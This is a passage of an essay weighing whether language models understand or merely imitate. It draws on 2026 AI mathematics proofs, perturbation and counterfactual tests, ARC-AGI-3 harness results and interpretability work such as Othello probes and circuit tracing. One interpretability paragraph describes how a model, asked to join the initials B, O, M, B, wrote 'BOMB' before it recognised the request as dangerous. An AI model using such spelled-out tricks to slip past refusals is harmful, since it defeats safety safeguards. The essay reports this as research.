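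A search of this kind only partly explains the result. After choosing a promising idea, the model still had to work out whether it succeeded. As Tsimerman points out, there are many ways to set up the construction, and each requires decisions about the size of the primes, the size of the region and how completely the primes must break up. These decisions affect one another. A model could get all the ingredients from familiar phrases in number theory, but not the fact that one combination makes B larger than A. To find that out, it would need patterns that track the quantities themselves, and the more closely they do, the harder it is to distinguish strong imitation from model-based competence.

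The problem also suited a system that combines what different specialists know. According to Bloom, a human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be useful and know an advanced part of number theory. Few people in discrete geometry know that part of number theory, whereas a model trained on the whole literature does. A model can also pursue an approach that a person might avoid for fear of wasting a month. This makes the disproof weaker evidence that the model has deeper insight than mathematicians, but it has little bearing on whether the model was representing the mathematics.

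Human help explains little in this case. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the proof in one go, and people then used another AI system to improve the presentation. People made the later simplifications. Sawin, for example, noticed that the model had used several primes where one would do.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and the missing failures

Wood also points out that we can't tell from one success how many failures came before it. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The results also owed more to recent human work than the announcement suggested. Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific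 American that two earlier papers showed people were still making progress on one of the ten problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. An unreleased model wrote them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If those figures are comparable, the model produced work that OpenAI chose to release on about 9 per cent of the problems. The true success rate could be lower, because some manuscripts are wrong or only partial solutions, or higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

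Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it, and revised fourteen more, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had computer-checked proofs by late November. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain possibly serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

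Opinions of the manuscripts vary widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks their release began a new era for mathematics. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also invented some of the questions, because these were so specialised that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. If so, the 9 per cent is even harder to interpret, because the model could have chosen questions it was able to answer.

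Selecting the best of many attempts can make a model look far more reliable than it is, but it can't yield a correct proof unless the model writes one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a system that merely writes plausible mathematics gets each one right half the time. It would produce a complete proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so choosing the best of 4,000 would not help. Selection is useful only if the system already gets most steps right. Selection does hide how often the model fails and whether it can detect its failures, and both are important for judging its functional understanding.

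### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Any gap makes the check fail, unless the author has marked it with a placeholder, which reviewers can search for. A proof that passes without placeholders is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, so critics can't dismiss a model's proof that passes as merely sounding right.

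People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. If somebody writes the unit-distance theorem in Lean but forgets to require that the points be different, the theorem has a trivial proof: with half of the points in one place and the other half one unit away, n²/4 pairs are at distance 1. Lean would accept this proof, though it has nothing to do with Erdős's problem.

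A formal proof can also rest on results that nobody has yet formalised. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit-distance disproof that assumes two older theorems, including the one by Golod and Shafarevich. The researchers compared the statements of both theorems with the original sources by hand. A separate version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

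On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had settled a famous question about whether fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the paper doesn't explain why the Lean proof works. A clear explanation published with a correct proof therefore doesn't by itself show that the system understood the proof.

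Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but the result doesn't show how a system found the proof. Lean's kernel, the program that does the checking, is perhaps the purest example of a system that handles linguistic forms without reference to meaning, yet its results are extremely reliable. This gives defenders of the parrot view an argument they lack in medicine. In mathematics, following rules about symbols is enough to guarantee a true conclusion, so a system can reach one without knowing what the symbols stand for.

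Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Lean checks whether each step is valid, not whether it helps prove the theorem. If ten valid steps are available at each stage of a 200-step proof, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail to prove the theorem. Something in the model has to pick out the useful steps. It might be a representation of the mathematical objects or a very refined sense of what usually comes next in proofs of a certain kind. The checked proof shows that the model can find useful steps, but not how it does so.

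### Proofs that nobody fully understands

The largest results of 2026 relied on human work to different degrees. According to Scientific American, the approach behind the Navier–Stokes solution came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Levent Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. Quanta Magazine reports that the company used 10,000 agents on the problem. The amount of computing power and the disputed history make the case a poor test of what one model can think of by itself.

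In October, OpenAI said that a model had solved half of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the Lean proof, which builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, in November. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks that the other half, for which no such groundwork exists, is still far off. An imitator that makes fewer slips than any expert would have its greatest advantage on a long task for which somebody has already worked out the method.

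The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had no such route. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library ran several independent checkers and certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

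Alpöge credits both himself and Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which settles an analogous question in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He adds that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

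If this is right, a human chose the direction, and we can't attribute the central idea to the model alone. But the model couldn't have been imitating Alpöge when it made advances that he couldn't yet follow. These steps weren't in the published literature, and generations of experts had failed to find them. A defender of strong imitation would have to say that patterns in existing proofs are general enough for a model to correctly extend a partly new method into mathematics that nobody had written down. That is possible, but such patterns would be very close to knowledge of the mathematics.

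James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, is excited by the proof but finds it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He notes that no human fully understands it yet. The Yang–Mills committee also doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof it reviewed.

The number theorist Dongryul Kim had a similar reaction to OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, the result simplified his own work, but he doesn't know whether anybody understands the proof, and experts had not finished checking it.

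These remarks are about human understanding. A model could understand a proof that people don't, but the usual way to find out is to question the model, and examiners can't easily do that when they can't follow the argument.

### What mathematicians mean by understanding

For many mathematicians, a proof is only part of the work. Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would not be satisfied until he knew why the answer was true. He uses models often and is happy to let them suggest the key idea of a proof. But he finds that they explain elementary details for paragraphs and bury the main point in a passing phrase. He has seen little evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

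Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London also stresses the importance of knowing why, according to 72news.ru. She calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Almost every human proof does too, so this doesn't show that the model understood less than a person would. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, worries more about people, and told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding.

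Gowers doubts that anyone will find a mathematical ability that people have and models lack entirely. He expects the remaining differences to be in efficiency, and he guesses that models will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too. If he is right, Idrissi's observation describes the models of 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

Someone who knows why a proof works can often say where its method will stop working. Sawin does this in his contribution to the unit-distance commentary. He asks whether the new method would also work for two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about points in three-dimensional space. For each, he identifies the quantity that becomes too small and explains why the method runs into serious obstacles. Examiners could ask a model such questions about its own proofs, as long as nobody has yet published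 the answers.

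## Does the skill survive when the familiar wording is removed?

Researchers can easily create a question whose answer nobody has published by changing one that a model already answers correctly. In a perturbation test, they keep the reasoning the same, change whatever the model could have memorised, and compare the scores. They might replace the numbers in a sum, reword it, or alter a rule that people take for granted.

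A model that relies on near-copying should fail as soon as the correct answer changes. If it relies on strong imitation, the drop in its score should depend on how common the new version is in text, so it should do well on a variation that thousands of people have written about and do badly on an equally simple one that they haven't. If it has model-based competence, familiarity should matter much less, and its score should drop mainly where the new version is harder to work out.

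People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a question. A British driver in France may look the wrong way at a junction even though she can explain the French rules. So a small drop in a model's score is weak evidence that it is only imitating. If people lose 10 points on the changed questions and a model loses 12, their drops are about the same. A drop of 60 points would be stronger evidence, but only if we knew that people lose far fewer points on the same questions.

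### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried this on eleven kinds of task, from programming to chess. They call the changed versions counterfactual tasks, because each alters a condition that people normally assume. For example, base-nine addition works like ordinary addition, except that we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, so 25 + 46 is 72 rather than 71.

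To check that the models had understood the instruction, the researchers asked them which number follows a given one. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got this right 90 per cent of the time in base nine. The table shows how often it added two-digit numbers correctly.

| Base | Answering at once | Working step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
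| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers write far more about bases 8 and 16. When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in 8 and 16, as strong imitation predicts.

The last column complicates this. Base nine has 5,184 possible addition problems with two two-digit numbers, so sixteen examples can't have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have had a procedure it could apply to new numbers, whether it learned the procedure from the examples or already had it and wasn't using it. Its earlier score therefore understated what it could do. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples helped less and less.

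GPT-4 did even worse at chess. The researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether four opening moves were legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although it could state the new starting squares every time. Its accuracy on a logic test fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent, when the premises contradicted common sense. GPT-4 apparently judged chess openings largely by their familiarity, while much of its skill at logic carried over. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

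The researchers didn't give the tasks to people, but they suspect that people would do worse if rushed and would manage with enough time. That seems right for the chess task, where a player could set up the board and look. GPT-4 also had the chance to write out its working, though it is debatable whether this amounts to enough time.

### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made much smaller changes. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. They used the templates to generate 50 new sets of 100 problems, which they gave to 25 models. Changing the names had little effect on scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical new set. Contamination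 would explain this, though the originals may also have been slightly easier. The score of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, barely dropped.

The researchers also point to how much scores varied from one set to another. The gap between the best and worst set was over 12 points for one small model and about 15 for another. Chance alone could produce much of that. If a model has an 85 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

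√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points,

and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 16. The gap would be smaller if some problems were reliably easier than others, but the variation is still weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

Scores also fell as problems got longer, which would happen to anyone who sometimes slips.

Accuracy fell further when a problem included a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. Suppose Anna picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many apples she has, but a model may subtract the five. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and showing the models solved examples with similar distractions didn't fix the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. This explanation fits the error well,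 because nearly every number in a school problem has a use, and a model that had learned to use them all would make this mistake. But pupils pick up the same habit, and without their scores we can't tell how much of the drop is peculiar to machines.

A system that understands a question should answer it equally well when the wording changes but the content doesn't. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models each answer 599 school science questions that the other had reworded, and their scores fell by between 6 and 10 points. Inspection by hand showed that some rewordings had added or lost information. If a model would normally be right 90 per cent of the time but has to guess among four options when a question is spoiled, spoiling about 9 per cent of the questions would cause a six-point drop. Sensitivity to wording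 probably explains some of the loss, but the test can't show how much.

These results all come from models that are now old, and the size of the drop varied widely even among them. When Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer from medical questions, the two reasoning models' scores fell the least.

### When the right answer is an unlikely one

Strong imitation also implies a pattern in which questions a model will get wrong. Thomas McCoy, who had shown in 2019 how BERT relied on shared words, described this pattern with colleagues in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict each word from the ones before it (autoregression) should do better on common tasks than on rare ones. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. The models of the time behaved as predicted.

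In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. One task was to decode messages in which every letter is shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "cat" becomes "omf". A shift of 13 is much more common online, but the two are equally easy for anyone who follows the rule.

The advantage of common tasks over rare ones was much smaller for o1 than for older models. Older models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. It also decoded the common and rare ciphers about equally well when the message was a likely sentence. The gap reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting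 them alphabetically than in reverse. It also produced far more hidden reasoning on the rarer versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even when its answers were right.

OpenAI's o1 still did much better when the answer was likely, decoding 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to o1's origins in next-word prediction. They are probably right, but a careful person might show a similar gap. Someone who decodes each letter correctly 99 per cent of the time will get through a 100-letter message without error only 37 per cent of the time. If the message makes sense, she will notice most of her slips, and if she catches nine in ten, the figure rises to 90 per cent. It would be better evidence of imitation if a model correctly decoded an odd word and then replaced it with a more ordinary one.

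Some later evidence suggests that reasoning training makes models more robust outside puzzles of this kind. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) looked at questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. It found signs that reasoning models handle altered versions of these questions better, but it could not measure the improvement or separate the effect of the training from the effect of giving a model longer to work.

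### Defining a concept and using it

Examiners can also keep the concept and change what the model has to do with it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a line that doesn't rhyme where it should, and then correctly says that the line doesn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

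They define it formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as a correct use (1) or an incorrect one (0), and f* is the right interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that only a person with the right interpretation can answer correctly:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Keystones exist for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define and write haiku incorrectly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. The concern about construct validity is therefore whether models misunderstand things in the same ways as people do. If they do, an exam written for people is a safe guide to a model's understanding.

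The researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time when writing an example that met set conditions, and just as often when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The researchers report this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that pure guessing, which gets half of such questions right, would score 1.

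The doubling is the same kind of correction for guessing that applies to GPQA scores, though *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that it makes the numbers look bigger. The post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues say they did not double.

Its other, more serious objection is that plenty of students memorise a definition and can't use it, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. Nobody measured how often people fail these tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct judgements as well as the definition, and found only a modest improvement. But in that analysis a model had to answer ten further questions correctly to count as understanding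 a concept, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time. Rhyme is also a questionable example, since a language model receives tokens rather than sounds.

If a model had nearly copied the definitions, which are easy to find online, we would expect it to state them correctly but apply them poorly. But near-copying doesn't so easily explain why the models met the set conditions in 60 per cent of their own examples.

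Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models were much more consistent, with scores of 0.16 for o1-mini, 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini, but they were not clearly better at using the concepts. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, against 36 per cent for the older kind of model from the same company. The two failed about the same share of the writing tasks.

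### Following rules against habit

In a September 2026 preprint, Zimmerman and colleagues used their invented languages to set an instruction against familiar wording. In one task, two prompts gave the models the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The other asked for a story in English. If models merely repeated what they had just read, the two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 57 per cent in the invented language and 0.2 per cent in English. Llama 3, the model closest to plain next-word prediction, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

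The translation tasks are more demanding. In one of them, verb endings change their meaning between two invented languages:

| Ending | In the first language | In the second language |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
| -kz | future | present |

To translate a sentence in the past tense, a model has to replace the ending "-qw" with "-jx". If it copies "-qw" instead, the translation is in the future tense. The full task combines about fifteen such rules, covering tense, word order, possession and family relations. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, which is a weak test, but Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer key exactly when it wrote out its working. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated passages, so near-copying is very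 unlikely.

Performance fell sharply when digits and punctuation marks replaced the letters. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the correct answer, Qwen3 had a median of 0.65 with its reasoning mode on and did much worse with it off. GPT-4o was next best with a median of 0.06, and two other models had medians of 0. The rules were only slightly more complicated than before, so much of the difficulty seems to have come from using familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways. People might find that hard too, but none took the test.

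These results are partial because the preprint is the first of two parts and covers only some of the planned rules. A copying mistake also affected the wording of one set of prompts. The models are fairly old, partly because Zimmerman and colleagues wanted some that were close to simple text predictors. They claim only that abstraction based on meaning exists in these models, not human-like understanding.

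The exact translations are hard to reconcile with the claim that surface patterns explain everything a model does. They don't rule out strong imitation in principle, because it allows for more general patterns, including patterns in how people apply a rule they have just read. But a model can't get fifteen interacting rules right in a new language without keeping track of which ending stands for which tense. For that small subject, at least, keeping track in this way is very close to model-based competence.

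### Games without instructions

All of these tests start from something familiar, such as addition, chess or a verb ending. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses as little familiar material as possible. It is a set of simple video games with no instructions, so the player has to learn the controls and the aim by experimenting, and then achieve the aim. People can solve all of the games. François Chollet, who began the ARC tests, thinks of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so the score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people.

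*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best language-model score of 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

The two September scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes its moves back and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and so gives the fair comparison with earlier scores. For the 99.9 per cent, the foundation used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it at any moment. These features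 typically condense or carry forward earlier material so that the important parts stay available. This helps because a game can last many moves, and a model that loses its notes on what a button does has to use more moves to find out again.

The Next Web's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is a fair warning against comparing 99.9 per cent with the March score. But a harness that manages a model's notes doesn't work out the rules of a game. People also remember the last few minutes when they play, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of what the model and its software can do together. The lower score suggests that the model alone is still poor at retaining what it has learned. The foundation does not claim that either score amounts to artificial general intelligence.

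Near-copying can't explain these scores, because the foundation keeps the games behind its verified results unpublished. Strong imitation also has trouble explaining them. Its defenders could have predicted the models' failure in March, since no expert had written about the games for the models to imitate. They now have to say that the models learned general patterns of exploring and testing from text about other things, or from practice. Practice is a real possibility, since some of the games are public, developers knew from March what kind of test to expect, and outsiders can't see how many similar games OpenAI used in training. This type of task may therefore have been much more familiar to Astra than to Opus 4.6, even if each game was new.

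### Which failures have shrunk

Newer models have largely overcome the failures that occur when a task is a rare version of a common one. Changing the numbers in a school problem hardly affected GPT-4o, o1 formed unusual acronyms almost perfectly, and ARC-AGI-3 no longer stumped the best models within six months of its release. Reasoning models also contradict themselves far less often. Defenders of strong imitation can explain each improvement by saying that the models learned more general patterns, but they then give up the prediction that made their view testable, that skill would decline as the material became less familiar.

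Other weaknesses persisted in reasoning models. o1 still got half of its cipher messages wrong when the answers were unlikely, DeepSeek-R1 often misused concepts that it could define, and Qwen3's translations got worse when ordinary symbols took on strange roles. All three models are well behind the current ones, so these results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do. A more recent sign that familiarity still misleads strong models comes from Ansari and colleagues, who found a few physics mistakes in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused a familiar step where it didn't apply. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in GPT-4, which solved the usual problem instead of the one it was given.

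## What researchers find inside the models

Strong imitation and model-based competence can give the same answer to the puzzle about Anna, but only a system with model-based competence keeps an internal record of which way she faces. Researchers can look for that record because anyone who has a network's parameters can read every intermediate number in its calculation, change some of them and rerun the steps that follow. Interpreting those numbers is the hard part.

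### Reading a representation and changing it

At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. To probe a model, researchers collect activations from many texts, label each with a fact (for Anna, the direction she faces) and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information.

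A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations also contain information about the input words, so a powerful probe might work out Anna's heading from those words even if the model doesn't. Or the model might encode the heading but not use it, in which case changing the encoded heading wouldn't change the model's output.

In an intervention, researchers alter the activations so that they encode a different fact, such as west instead of south, then let the model finish its answer. Model-based competence requires that the answer depend causally on the encoded fact, and only an intervention tests this. The test succeeds only if the new answer is the one the altered fact implies, because scrambling the activations at random would change the answer too.

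### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. Every move must flip at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs across the board, and a single move can change the colours of many discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules and no board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games.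 That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen, so near-copying can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates at the best layer.

| Model | Simple (linear) probe | More flexible probe |
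|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained model's activations also contain traces of the moves, so a probe that computed the board from the moves should have done well on this model too. The probe did badly, which means that training produced most of the information about the board in the trained model's activations.

Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the model's activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the adjustment cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

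The impossible boards are the best evidence here against strong imitation. No sequence of moves leads to them, so the model can't have learned what usually comes next. It has to compute the legal moves from the board position its activations now encode, which means it has model-based competence in this one small world.

Later work has strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simple probe works well on the same model if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour. The earlier probe had failed because it used colour, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered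 the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The finding is evidently not limited to one network, although this accuracy doesn't add to the evidence that the models use their representation of the board.

Gilestro lists similar findings from other studies. In one, researchers read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of Llama 2 models, which had been trained only on text. The 2021 parrots paper denied that machine text rests on a model of the world, but these models had learned a rough part of one from text alone. Gilestro accepts that a sceptic can say the models encode such things only because they help with prediction. That is probably why they encode them, but the encoding still represents where cities are.

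### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a much less flattering result. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits very accurately. The forces behind those orbits follow Newton's law,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had found this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training and then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

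The failure is striking because accurate orbits already contain the force. If a planet is at x₋, x and x₊ at three moments separated by a short time Δt, its acceleration is approximately

(x₊ − 2x + x₋) / Δt²,

and multiplying by the planet's mass gives the force. A model that predicts x₊ well has therefore done something equivalent to getting the acceleration right, but this one had not organised what it knew around a law that it could reuse. Astronomers were once in a similar position. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, and people could predict with them for decades before Newton published his explanation in 1687.

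Vafa and colleagues also examined models trained on Othello. When they adapted one to reconstruct the board, its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the correct ones. This is consistent with Li's intervention, which tested only legal moves. The experiments suggest that training on prediction makes a model represent the distinctions required for its predictions and perhaps few others. If so, a high score on diagnosis could show that a model represents the features that distinguish diseases in case notes, but not that it represents how the diseases work.

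The planetary model was small and trained only on orbits, so its failure doesn't show what a chatbot trained on physics textbooks would do. A model might also contain a law that a little extra training fails to reveal, just as the first Othello probe missed a representation of the board that was there. Still, the planetary model is a clear counterexample to the claim that accurate prediction implies a grasp of causes.

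### From Dallas to Austin

Large chatbots are harder to study because each artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation. The approximation has 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming. Researchers trace how features affect one another to produce a particular word. This gives them a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening on that model.

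In their simplest example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it could have first identified the state as Texas. The tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

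The answer therefore depends on an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the reply. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, the kind of shortcut a sceptic would expect, and both routes contributed to the same word. They report finding such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, so a model can both reason and associate in producing a single answer.

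Another example bears on the claim that models only recombine linguistic forms. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were central to its answers in all three. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt it was answering. The shared features work across three languages, one of them in a different script, so they don't represent particular words.

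The same model sometimes did stitch forms together. The researchers gave it a phrase whose words began with B, O, M and B, and asked it to join the initials and explain how to make the result. The model chose the letters through separate processes and wrote "BOMB" without combining them into the idea of a bomb, though a reader would have assumed that it understood the word. It identified the request as dangerous and began to refuse only after it had written the word and started to answer.

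### How a model adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 by combining two results, rather than by adding the units and carrying the one. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The features for a final 6 and 9 also became active outside explicit addition problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped the model predict the year 1995, because each volume number differs from its year by 1959. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorising strings such as "36 + 59 = 95" would not by itself explain why the model uses the same features to predict a journal's date.

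In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found a broader version of this in several other language models and called it a "bag of heuristics". They identified a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the probability of matching answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one group might raise the probability of results between 150 and 180, another of those between 140 and 160, and a third of those ending in 8, and only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums, and that most of their accuracy comes from combining these heuristics.

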